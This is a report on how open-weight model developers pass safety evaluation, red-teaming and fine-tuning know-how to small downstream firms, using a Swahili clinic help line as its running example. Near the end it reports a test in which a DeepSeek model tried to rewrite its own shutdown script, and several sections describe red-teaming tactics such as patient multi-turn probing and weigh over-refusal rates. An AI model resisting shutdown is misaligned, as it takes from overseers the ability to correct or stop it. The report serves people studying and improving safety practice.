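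Swahili would give the firm a further problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an AI grader's verdicts on replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in ten languages. Of 311 Swahili replies, the grader marked 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. It marked none of the English replies as invalid. The Swahili failure rate is 41 per cent if the total includes the invalid replies and 59 per cent if it excludes them. Somebody who reads Swahili would have to look at the 94 replies to decide which figure is more sensible.

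An experienced evaluator also checks whether a test can detect failures. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. The firm could download a derivative whose maker has deliberately removed its refusals. If that model also appears to fail only 2 per cent of the time, something is wrong with the prompts or the grader, and the help line's good score can't be trusted. This check would take an hour or two, but a beginner would have to know to try it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish their scores.

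### Red-teaming

Written guidance on red-teaming is thinner. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has not agreed on its scope, its structure or how to assess the results. The most detailed public account by an experienced team comes from Microsoft, whose red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model that guides this work. It covers the system under test, the person the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness they exploit and the resulting harm.

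The team recommends starting with the harm and working backwards. For the help line, the harm might be that a child gets too much medicine. The person who causes it need not be malicious, and here would probably be a worried parent who gives the child's weight in the wrong unit. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it goes to an innocent user than when it goes to an attacker, and note that most research covers only attackers. The firm could copy the template in minutes, but it would need to know the clinic to think of the parent.

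The firm then needs people to do the probing. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who do or oversee red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. One company recruited unusually aggressive users, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One interviewee warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. This is a problem for a firm whose five employees all built the product.

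Outside experts help, but they also miss things. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot recommended well-established questionnaires, but users found these confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming a language model. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an alliance with outside testers, saying that many of the most serious failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate.

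Probing a model may be easier than its reputation suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work as well as attacks that require heavy computation, and sometimes better. Patience matters more than computing power, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. Yet 19 of Alvarado Garcia's 22 interviewees tested only single messages.

Opinions on automation differ. Microsoft's team says that its own software let it move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support. Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, describing them as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Microsoft's engineers built a tool for their own work and can adapt it, whereas the interviewees were mostly judging what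 was available. One interviewee said that human experts have to write the first examples in any new field before automation can help.

Some organisations have reduced the work to a checklist. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A checklist is easy to hand to a new team but, like any fixed test, it misses problems it doesn't cover.

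After probing, testers triage their findings by deciding which ones matter. Ordinary software faults are usually reproducible, and Microsoft publishes a scale for ranking attacks on machine-learning systems. Harmful text is harder to rank. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tester who gets one bad answer often does not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened, or whether everyone would call it harmful. Repeating the prompt helps testers estimate how likely the answer is to recur. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. The team relies on experts for medicine and other specialised subjects because AI graders are less reliable there.

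The last step is to turn findings into tests. If the model gives a wrong dose when a parent mixes Swahili and English, the firm should write several new prompts of this kind, use some for training and keep the rest for evaluation. If red-teaming produces three failures in 100 attempts, the firm should not report that as a failure rate because, as Kaur explains, a tester who adapts each message to the previous answer has run one trial, however many messages it took.

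A good manual would not solve the organisational problems. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a deep fault is expensive. One recalled a manager hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Interviewees also reported distress from reading or viewing harmful material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. In Mombasa, the same people would be looking for faults and trying to meet the delivery date they had promised the clinic.

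### Safety fine-tuning

Fixing the faults begins with a written policy on when the model should answer, answer with a warning, refer the patient to a person, or refuse. The firm can borrow the format from a large developer but not the content. For example, if someone writes that they have taken too many tablets, a flat refusal is dangerous, and the right reply depends on which emergency services are nearby.

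Developers then use the policy to write training examples. Scripts can mix these with the nurses' exchanges and run the training. Researchers have also published recipes, such as the 3 per cent share of safety examples that worked for chat summaries. Choosing examples that teach the intended distinction is harder. If every example about opioids ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anyone who mentions opioids.

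Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Testers look for faults, developers train the model to correct them, and the testers try again, because a correction can introduce new faults. The method is public, but developers learn from experience when another round is no longer worth the money.

Safety fine-tuning can also backfire, as the title of the study with the Swahili replies indicates, so the firm has to retest everything, not only the faults it meant to fix. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of safety training for longer conversations, is an example of thorough testing. It used 3,738 held-out dialogues to measure safety, 590 prompts to measure over-refusal, and further tests of conversation and general ability. The firm has only 100 harmless prompts, and its model wrongly refused nine of them, which is compatible with a true over-refusal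 rate of anywhere from 5 to 16 per cent.

Even with precise results, the developer would still have to judge which version to release. Suppose safety fine-tuning lowers harmful compliance from 12 to 4 per cent and raises over-refusal from 9 to 15 per cent. Suppose that of every 10,000 messages to the help line, 20 are harmful and 500 are harmless but look alarming. For every 10,000 messages, the new version would give one or two fewer harmful answers and wrongly turn away 30 more patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmful answers would have led to and whether the 30 patients could reach a nurse some other way.

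The work also has to be repeated for every new derivative, so the contractor in Dar es Salaam must test again after training the adapter for the pharmacies.

The costs in the table below are rough estimates for a firm like the one in Mombasa. Computing is cheap throughout, and most of the expense is the time of people who know the patients, the languages or the medicine.

| Step | How much can be written down | Skill needed | Likely cost |
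|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety evaluation** | | | |
| Choose risks | Little: lists exist, but not priorities | Knowledge of the patients and the product | 1–2 days |
| Write harmful and matched harmless prompts | Some: public datasets need checking and adapting | Medical knowledge, both languages | 2–4 weeks for about 600 of each |
| Calculate the number of prompts | Nearly all, except which difference matters | Basic statistics, clinical judgement | A few hours |
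| Run the test before and after training | Nearly all | Programming | 1 day and a few dollars |
| Check the grader | Some: the procedure, but not how to spot odd results | Careful reading, medical knowledge, statistics | 2–4 days |
| **Red-teaming** | | | |
| Write a threat model | Some: templates exist | Knowledge of the product, imagination | Half a day |
| Recruit testers | Little | Contacts outside the firm | Several days, plus fees |
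| Probe the model | Little: known tricks, but not how to find new ones | Practice, patience, both languages | 3–5 days a round |
| Triage the findings | Little for harmful text, more for security faults | Medical judgement | 1–2 days a round |
| Turn findings into tests | Some | Test design | 1–2 days a round |
| **Safety fine-tuning** | | | |
| Write a policy | Some: the format, but not the local content | Medical and legal knowledge | 2–5 days |
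| Build examples | Some | Good writing, medical knowledge | A few days for about 90 |
| Mix the data and train | Nearly all | Programming | One night and a few dollars |
| Retest and choose a version | Nearly all of the testing, little of the choice | Statistics, clinical judgement | 2–3 days a round |

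## Absorptive capacity and the cost of moving know-how

The firm in Mombasa can download formulas, scripts and templates for free, but its five employees still have to learn to use them. Economists and management researchers have studied the cost of such learning since the 1970s, mostly in manufacturing. Their central idea is absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply knowledge from outside. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows.

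They start from a finding in psychology that people remember new things by connecting them to things they already know. In one study they cite, students who knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. But practice on one kind of problem helps with the next only if the learner has continued long enough to master the first, so developers would probably retain little from an afternoon webinar on red-teaming.

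Organisations also need people who can pass knowledge on. Many rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside research and translates it for colleagues, but those colleagues need some background too. If an engineer in Mombasa works out that 100 prompts are too few, whoever promised the clinic a delivery date has to understand why that matters. Hiring an expert helps less than one might expect, because newcomers take a long time to learn a firm's own problems and routines.

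A firm builds absorptive capacity with almost no extra effort when the new knowledge is close to its daily work. The engineers in Mombasa already train models, so a new fine-tuning script would give them little trouble. Designing a safety test takes statistics and clinical judgement, which their daily work does not teach, so they would have to set aside time to learn. Cohen and Levinthal note that a firm may not even think of making this investment, because it needs some absorptive capacity already to recognise the value of having it. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing can become locked out, because it overlooks the signs that the field matters and catching up gets harder.

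### The equation

Economists used to treat published knowledge rather like a radio signal, which everyone nearby receives at no cost. Cohen and Levinthal had challenged this view in a 1989 paper, which the *Economic Journal* later reprinted with a commentary by Aghion and Jaravel, *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. When a company copies an idea cheaply, they argued, it has usually paid already, through years of related research. Their equation for the knowledge a firm gains is:

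z = M + g × (s × R + T)

- z is the addition to the firm's technical knowledge.
- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- g is its absorptive capacity, the share of public knowledge that it can take in and use, from 0 to 1.
- R is the research of all the other firms in the industry.
- s is the share of that research that becomes public, from 0 to 1.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories.

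A firm's own research adds directly to its stock of knowledge (z) and raises the share of outside knowledge it can absorb (g), although each additional unit of research raises g by less than the last. For a given amount of research, g is lower when the outside knowledge is complex, changes quickly, builds on many earlier findings or does not address the firm's needs. Most AI safety research fits this description for a firm building a help line in Swahili.

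Here is an example with invented numbers, where one unit is what a developer learns in a day of its own safety research. Suppose other developers do 1,000 units of research and publish 30 per cent of it, and universities and public institutes add 100 units. The pool of public knowledge is then 0.3 × 1,000 + 100 = 400 units. The firm in Mombasa spends five days on its own testing and can use 1 per cent of the pool:

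z = 5 + 0.01 × 400 = 9

If the other developers publish 60 per cent of their research instead, the pool grows to 700 units and z rises to 12. The firm gains 3 units from 300 units of new guidance. The table compares this firm with one that does more testing of its own.

| Own research (M) | Share absorbed (g) | Knowledge gained, pool of 400 | Knowledge gained, pool of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.01 | 9 | 12 |
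| 20 days | 0.03 | 32 | 41 |
| 200 days | 0.20 | 280 | 340 |

With the smaller pool, 15 extra days of testing add 23 units of know-how, 15 from the work itself and 8 from understanding more of what others have published. The large company in the last row gains 60 units from the extra publications, twenty times as much as the firm that tests for five days, although the small firm's know-how grows by a third and the large company's by only about a fifth. If a sound safety evaluation takes 30 units, the small firm can reach that level by testing more, but the new publications alone leave it far short.

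The 15 extra days also yield more when the pool is larger, 29 units instead of 23. Publishing more guidance might therefore encourage firms to do more testing of their own. But Aghion and Jaravel warn that when absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not strengthen the incentive to build that capacity, and those who lag can fall further behind.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on the research spending of 1,719 business units in 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Basic science is usually harder for a firm to use than applied science because it isn't aimed at the firm's problems. Research spending did rise with the importance of basic science to an industry, and it fell slightly with the importance of applied science. Spending also responded more to knowledge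 from universities than from equipment suppliers, whose advice is closer to what their customers need.

This is decent evidence that companies do research in order to learn, but it is indirect because the data cover what firms spent, not what they learned. If the reasoning carries over to AI, the firm in Mombasa should find an upstream developer's instructions for its own model easier to use than a university's general paper on safety.

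### From reading a guide to using it

Zahra and George's *Absorptive capacity* (2002) divides the process into four stages. A firm acquires knowledge, assimilates it, transforms it by combining it with what the firm already knows, and exploits it. The first two stages make up potential capacity, and the last two make up realised capacity. Abe and Saito's *Reviewing the Usefulness of Absorptive Capacity Model* (2019) reports that later studies supported some of the propositions Zahra and George based on this division.

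The firm in Mombasa acquires the International Network's guide to running evaluations when it downloads the file. It assimilates the guide when its engineers understand why they should read some of the answers themselves. Transforming it might mean working with a nurse to write paired prompts about children's doses, and exploiting it means running those prompts before every release. An engineer who can explain over-refusal but has never measured it has only potential capacity, yet would pass a survey that asked about familiarity with the term.

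How much a firm learns also depends on who is teaching it. *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (Lane and Lubatkin, 1998) treats absorptive capacity as a relationship between one student and one teacher, and points out that the original definition implies a firm can learn equally well from every other organisation. A firm learns more when it and its teacher have overlapping knowledge, similar structures and pay policies, and a similar idea of what their business is about. A company in Nairobi that had already tested a Swahili health chatbot might therefore teach the firm more than Alibaba could, even if Alibaba's staff know far more about safety.

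In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) measured learning between alliance partners by counting how often they cited each other's patents. They found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly. Learning also rose and then fell over the course of an alliance, so a long partnership does not guarantee a steady flow of know-how.

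### Why good practices fail to spread inside companies

Know-how often fails to transfer even between units of the same company, where secrecy and contracts are smaller obstacles. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to a costing method, and each required many people to work together. For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party. They returned 271 questionnaires, rating how difficult the transfer had been and the extent to which each of nine possible barriers was present.

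Szulanski analysed the replies with canonical correlation, which weights the barriers and the difficulties so that the two weighted mixes correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. The barrier with the largest weight, 0.53, was the adopting unit's lack of absorptive capacity. Next came causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why a practice works) at 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the units at 0.33. Lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18 for the adopting unit and 0.05 for the teaching unit. Managers had typically blamed motivation, citing jealousy between divisions, poor incentives and resistance to change.

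Downstream developers face all three main barriers to transferring know-how. Mixing safety examples into the training data worked for chat summaries but largely failed for general questions and answers. A firm that copies the method without knowing why the results differed cannot predict which result it will get. The firm in Mombasa also has no relationship with the company that trained its model.

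The low weights for motivation are less convincing. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to, so motivation probably varied too little to show its full effect. A five-person firm whose client has never asked for a safety test is in a different position. The main analysis also used only 87 of the 271 replies, and Szulanski regards only the three largest weights as stable. The sample included few abandoned transfers, although they might have been the most instructive.

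In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to local conditions made transfers across borders significantly harder in their data on 122 transfers, although they had expected it to make them easier. The clinic's patients write in Swahili, so the firm must still adapt an English test. But if it first reproduces a published score with the unchanged test, it can tell a bad translation from a software fault.

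### Sticky information

Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Some information is sticky, or costly to move, because it is tacit, and some because there is so much of it that nobody knows in advance which part will matter. One scientist gave the example of copying a gravity-wave detector. The way the builder glued the sensors might be critical, and the builder might forget to mention that a technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

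When two parties each hold sticky information, the work tends to move back and forth between them. In a study of 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards, engineers moved between the factory and their laboratory about twice per fault, and in some cases seven times. A Danish bakery developing a cake for a British retailer sent five versions over three months, because the retailer could judge local tastes and the bakery knew how to bake. The firm in Mombasa knows how its patients write, and the upstream developer knows how it trained the model to refuse. The two don't work together in this way, so the firm has to find out by trial and error how the refusal training interacts with the way its patients write.

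Buyers of custom computer chips used to describe the chip they wanted, wait for an expensive prototype, find its faults and send it back. Manufacturers found it cheaper to build their knowledge of the production process into software that customers could use to design and test chips themselves. This is embodied knowledge, which is know-how built into a tool so that the user benefits without learning it. A safety equivalent might be a program that calculates the sample size, runs the prompts and reports the uncertainty, while a nurse writes the questions about medicines.

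Von Hippel also explains who has reason to pay for such a tool. If a manufacturer expects n customers to need the same information, its incentive to make that information easier to use is n times as great as for a single customer. Alibaba's n is very large because Qwen has many derivatives. But a chip manufacturer sold chips to each customer, whereas companies such as Airbnb use Qwen without paying Alibaba. An upstream developer may therefore build far fewer safety tools than its users need, unless it profits in some other way, for example by selling cloud services.

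### How much a transfer costs

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, added up the cost of the resources that companies needed to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. According to von Hippel, the study covered 26 projects, and transfer made up between 2 and 59 per cent of total project costs, with an average of 19 per cent. These figures cover know-how about methods, organisation and quality control, but not what the companies had already spent on machines, blueprints and specifications. They therefore show how much companies may still have to pay after the documents have arrived.

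For a help line that took 100 working days, passing on the know-how would take 19 days on average, with a range of 2 to 59. These figures are a poor basis for a budget, because they come from factory projects in which both sides cooperated fully. The range is more informative than the average, because a single figure for the cost of passing on safety know-how would be of little use if costs varied almost thirtyfold among industrial projects with willing teachers. The firm in Mombasa does not have to pay anyone to teach it, but it also has nobody to ask, which could slow its learning.

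### What the theories predict

The table lists four predictions about downstream developers for testing these theories, and what would count against each.

| Prediction | Reasoning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools spread faster than judgement | Cohen and Levinthal expect innovations built into equipment to spread faster than those that require expertise | Small teams tune guard models and write local tests about as often as they install ready-made ones |
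| Awareness exceeds practice, especially for tacit skills | Zahra and George separate potential from realised capacity | The gap is no wider for checking a grader than for running a script |
| Teams close to an experienced laboratory learn more | Lane and Lubatkin stress similarity, and Szulanski the relationship | Distant teams with equal skills and the same documents do just as well |
| Better documents help experienced teams most | In the equation, g multiplies whatever others publish | Clearer guidance improves beginners' tests by as much as experts' |

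The theory predicts that more people will have heard of safety evaluation than carry it out, and that this gap should depend on the skill involved. The gap should also be narrower in teams with relevant experience, even if those teams are just as short of time. Predicting only that a gap exists would be trivial, because hardly anyone practises something they have never heard of.

Lack of time, rather than limited absorptive capacity, could explain some of these patterns. Installing a guard model might take an hour, while writing 600 good prompts takes weeks, so a highly skilled but busy team would also start with the guard model. A fair test would pay all the teams for the weeks of work but train only some of them. If the untrained teams did the work equally well, a lack of know-how was not holding them back. Studies of teams near large laboratories need similar care, because such teams often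 also have more money and more demanding customers.

### Weaknesses of the theory

More than 10,000 publications cite the concept of absorptive capacity, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, yet researchers still struggle to measure it. Many have used research spending as a stand-in, which works badly for downstream developers. A five-person firm may have no research budget, and a start-up that spends millions on training models may not know how to check a grader. In *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (2010), Volberda, Foss and Lyles questioned how much the measure reveals even among larger firms. When firms pass knowledge to each other, they wrote, research spending matters less than how similar the firms are. The patent citations that Schildt and colleagues used would not help much either, because people who fine-tune open models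 seldom patent the result.

The theory can also become circular. If researchers infer a firm's absorptive capacity from how well it learned, they cannot then use that capacity to explain the learning. Szulanski's study comes close to this circularity. The people who rated the adopting unit's capacity already knew how the transfer had gone, and anyone who remembers a difficult transfer may well conclude that the unit was unprepared. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring prior knowledge, which Cohen and Levinthal emphasize, before any teaching starts. For safety evaluation, they could ask whether anyone on the team has calculated a sample size or compared a grader's verdicts with their own.

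Later authors mostly responded by dividing the concept into parts. Lane, Salk and Lyles (2001), in *Absorptive capacity, learning, and performance in international joint ventures*, looked separately at how joint ventures understand, assimilate and apply a foreign parent company's knowledge, and proposed different causes for each. Easterby-Smith, Graca and colleagues describe three competing models. Volberda and colleagues mapped the literature and found that it concentrated on outcomes and neglected individual people and organisational design. They proposed a model that combines these missing elements. This makes the theory more realistic, but it can still be circular if its users infer capacity from results.

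Most of this research also predates capable chatbots. An engineer in Mombasa can now ask one to explain McNemar's test or write the code for it, which should make codified know-how much easier to absorb. A chatbot probably helps less when the engineer does not realise that a test is needed, or needs to know how a frightened local parent would describe an overdose.

Incentives are a more serious gap. Cohen and Levinthal assume that new knowledge raises a firm's earnings, but a safety test may earn the firm in Mombasa nothing if the clinic pays for accurate answers and never asks about harmful ones. Lane and Lubatkin partly address incentives by including pay policies, and Lane, Salk and Lyles add trust between the parent companies, but neither addition covers a customer who does not care about harmful answers.

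The theory also tends to locate the problem in the learner, when someone else may be withholding the knowledge or preventing its use. Von Hippel does count a provider's decision to charge for information as a cause of stickiness. But if an upstream developer keeps its safety data confidential, more study in Mombasa will not reveal what the data contain. Power also matters inside firms. The manager in China who hinted that the red team should let the defenders win did not lack absorptive capacity, and more training for the testers would not have changed the result.

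## What model documentation passes on

Documentation is the easiest way to pass on know-how, because the upstream developer writes a model card once and everyone who downloads the model gets it. Few cards explain how the developer tested the model. If they did, the firm in Mombasa could repeat the tests on its help line.

### Cards for the most popular models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

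The team measured how thoroughly the cards covered safety by counting words associated with twelve kinds of risk from a list by NIST. Many of the words are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so a card that praises a model's multilingual capabilities is counted under both. The team found words from the chemical, biological and nuclear list in 256 cards, but probably far fewer discuss weapons. The 75.2 per cent may be too high for the same reason.

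A model's popularity did not predict the depth of its card. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in word counts (R² < 0.01), whichever form of regression the team tried. Popularity might still matter across the whole platform, because word counts are a crude measure, which weakens any correlation, and all 500 models are popular. But the counts differed clearly between developers. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the words, while Qwen cards had few, which suggests that documentation mostly follows each company's habits. Qwen also has more derivatives than any other family, so many downstream developers start from a card with little safety information.

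### Warnings that nobody can test

Chae and colleagues criticise safety sections that rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". This warning applies to practically every language model, and it leaves out which requests produce harmful content, in which languages, how often and at what settings, and whether the developer ran any tests. An engineer in Mombasa can understand the warning and still not know what to do about it. Most importantly, it gives no baseline figure, so the engineer's firm cannot tell whether its own training has made the model worse.

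Suppose the card instead reported that the model complied with 9 of 600 harmful health requests in English and 41 of the same 600 in Swahili, named the grader and the temperature, and linked to the prompts. The engineers would know from the card that Swahili needs more attention, and they could run the prompts on the original model and then on the help line.

Model cards also rarely list the other models that influenced a model's behaviour. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers, and the trained model can pick up the other's style of refusing. If the help line refuses harmless questions in an odd way, the firm cannot trace this to its source.

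### Use policies and licences

A use policy shows downstream developers which uses worry the upstream developer, and this could help a small firm decide which risks to test. Some developers write the policy into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama, while Google publishes a separate policy for Gemma and refers to it in the model cards. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen covers high-risk uses, which might well include a clinic's help line. But neither Qwen's model cards nor its licences mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of their sample, and counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share of models with one.

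Licences can also contradict use policies. About 61 per cent of the 500 models had a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which software developers wrote to let anyone use a program for any purpose. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require users to accept its terms, and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues conclude that a developer who adds a use policy to it therefore gives contradictory instructions. They also doubt that a court would enforce a policy that users can reach only through a link, because American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users were not clearly told about.

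Their remedy is a revised Apache licence for models, with a use policy attached. This would make the rules clearer but teach developers very little about safety testing. The firm in Mombasa does not want to build weapons or deceive anyone, and a list of forbidden uses does not explain how to test whether its model gives the wrong dose.

### A larger sample and a tool that missed text

Erfan and colleagues examined 97,940 models, including many that are far less popular. They used an automated tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to turn each model's page into a standard inventory. Only 16.7 per cent of the inventories stated technical limitations, and 9.8 per cent contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of these were more than placeholder text.

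Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training, scored zero. It is very unlikely that none of the 97,940 models had a stated purpose, so the tool probably missed text that was there, possibly because section headings vary. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards and found usage information under 97 different section names. A program that looks for one or two standard headings would miss most of it.

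Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appear. They checked 100 inventories by hand against the tool's own reports, so the check could not reveal text that the tool had missed on the original page. The figures of 16.7 and 9.8 per cent are therefore best read as minimums.

Mamirov and colleagues found some mention of safety evaluation in about 65 of their 100 model cards, though seldom in any depth. Estimates of how many cards address safety range from 10 to 75 per cent, depending on the sample and on what counts as addressing it. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a developer can't repeat a test from a mention alone.

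One of Erfan's comparisons is less affected by the tool's faults. Among text-generating models whose pages linked to a research paper and named their datasets, 61.6 per cent stated limitations and 26.4 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. Among those with neither a paper nor datasets, the figures were 6.7 and 4.8 per cent. The same tool processed both groups, so much of the gap is probably real, although some of it may arise because researchers use more standard headings. Developers who follow academic documentation practices seem more likely to pass on what they know about a model's limitations.

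### What leading developers report

Large developers often put the details in a technical report, so a thin model card may not be the whole record. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read both kinds of document for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for five safeguards that matter especially for open-weight models:

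| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist later tampering | None |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 of 10 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Ways to trace where copies and derivatives came from | None |

The six mentions varied widely in length. IBM gave data curation a full section for Granite 3.3, while Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. None of the five safeguards appeared in the documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 and two other model families.

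Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. Their table also leaves out ordinary safety fine-tuning, guard models and standard safety tests, because developers of closed models use these too. The firm in Mombasa needs those practices most, so a report with a blank row in the table may still be useful to it. The missing tampering tests are still a loss, because deliberately retraining a model to see how its behaviour changes is the part of an upstream developer's testing that comes closest to what happens downstream.

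### Three recent releases

The review covers models up to October 2025, and practice has since diverged. Thinking Machines, an American company, tested its Inkling models more widely than most developers do before publishing the weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst capabilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of these, Handshake AI, tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or self-harm. An internal test paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, and a clinic's help line needs a test of the same design.

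The company summarises its internal results as in line with those of other open-weight models. This answers the company's own question of whether releasing Inkling would add to existing risks. A downstream developer could reuse the evaluation design, but would need the prompts and scores to compare a derivative model with the original.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. Anyone planning to build on GLM-5.2 would want to know this, but the information came from SaferAI, not Z.ai. The results do not show whether the model would help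 a patient forge a prescription.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to the journalist 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, each new model's documentation must cover technical details, the licence, intended uses, known limitations, the training data, the risks that DeepSeek assessed, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release. DeepSeek also promises to give downstream deployers the information they need to use a model safely in their own setting.

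The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. If the new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release it under the normal procedure. If it matches or exceeds that model, it needs further analysis, tests without guardrails and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only after recording a margin of safety.

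Tests without guardrails matter a great deal to downstream developers. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. In one test from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the company's filters and 40 per cent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An engineer who tried the model on DeepSeek's website before downloading it would not have seen how it behaves without the filters.

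As written, this is the most useful of the three commitments, but it has no track record yet. 程's list of required contents does not include test prompts or instructions for retesting, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The licensing problem may also recur. The policy promises licence and use terms that cover all four kinds of risk, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence.

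### What a useful handover would contain

Downstream developers need material they can run, copy or check. The table lists four items, with the main objection to publishing each and a possible answer.

| Item | What the firm in Mombasa could do with it | Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts, settings and grader | Reproduce the published score, then test its own model in the same way | Some prompts are dangerous, and developers can train a model to pass a known test | Publish prompts about everyday harms and keep a second set private |
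| Safety training recipe | Add suitable examples to the nurses' exchanges | Attackers could exploit the original examples | Write new examples for downstream use |
| Known failures | Write tests for them and warn the clinic | Attackers could use the list | Publish the faults that hurt ordinary users |
| Retest instructions | Know which tests to repeat after training or quantizing | Writing them takes staff time | Write them once for all derivatives |

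Chae and colleagues have drafted a "safety card" that would supply some of this information. It has spaces for known failures, the size of the test set, the grader and the date, and a box for stating that nobody has systematically tested safety across languages. It also includes advice for downstream developers to retest after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and to mark which parts of the original card still apply.

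The draft is weaker on measurement. It makes benchmark scores optional because its designers care more about which models influenced the new one. It includes a question about whether test data are available but does not require them. After fine-tuning, it recommends at least a spot check of key scenarios, which would reveal that a model had stopped refusing altogether but would miss smaller losses that take hundreds of prompts to detect.

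### Why upstream developers hold back

Misuse is the most serious reason to withhold information, and it is why Hsiung and colleagues advised keeping safety data confidential. A complete list of successful attacks would also help attackers. Thinking Machines describes a similar tension over access to models, since people building defences need capable models but wider access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It favours widening access in stages and vetting defenders. Developers could treat their most sensitive test prompts the same way, although vetting tends to favour well-known institutions over a five-person firm.

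Casper and colleagues want more openness about methods and evaluations, as well as weights. Their case is strongest for ordinary harms. A prompt about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler gives an attacker nothing new, so the risk of bioweapons is a poor reason to withhold it. A downstream firm also doesn't need the original safety data to use a training recipe, because it can mix in examples that someone else wrote.

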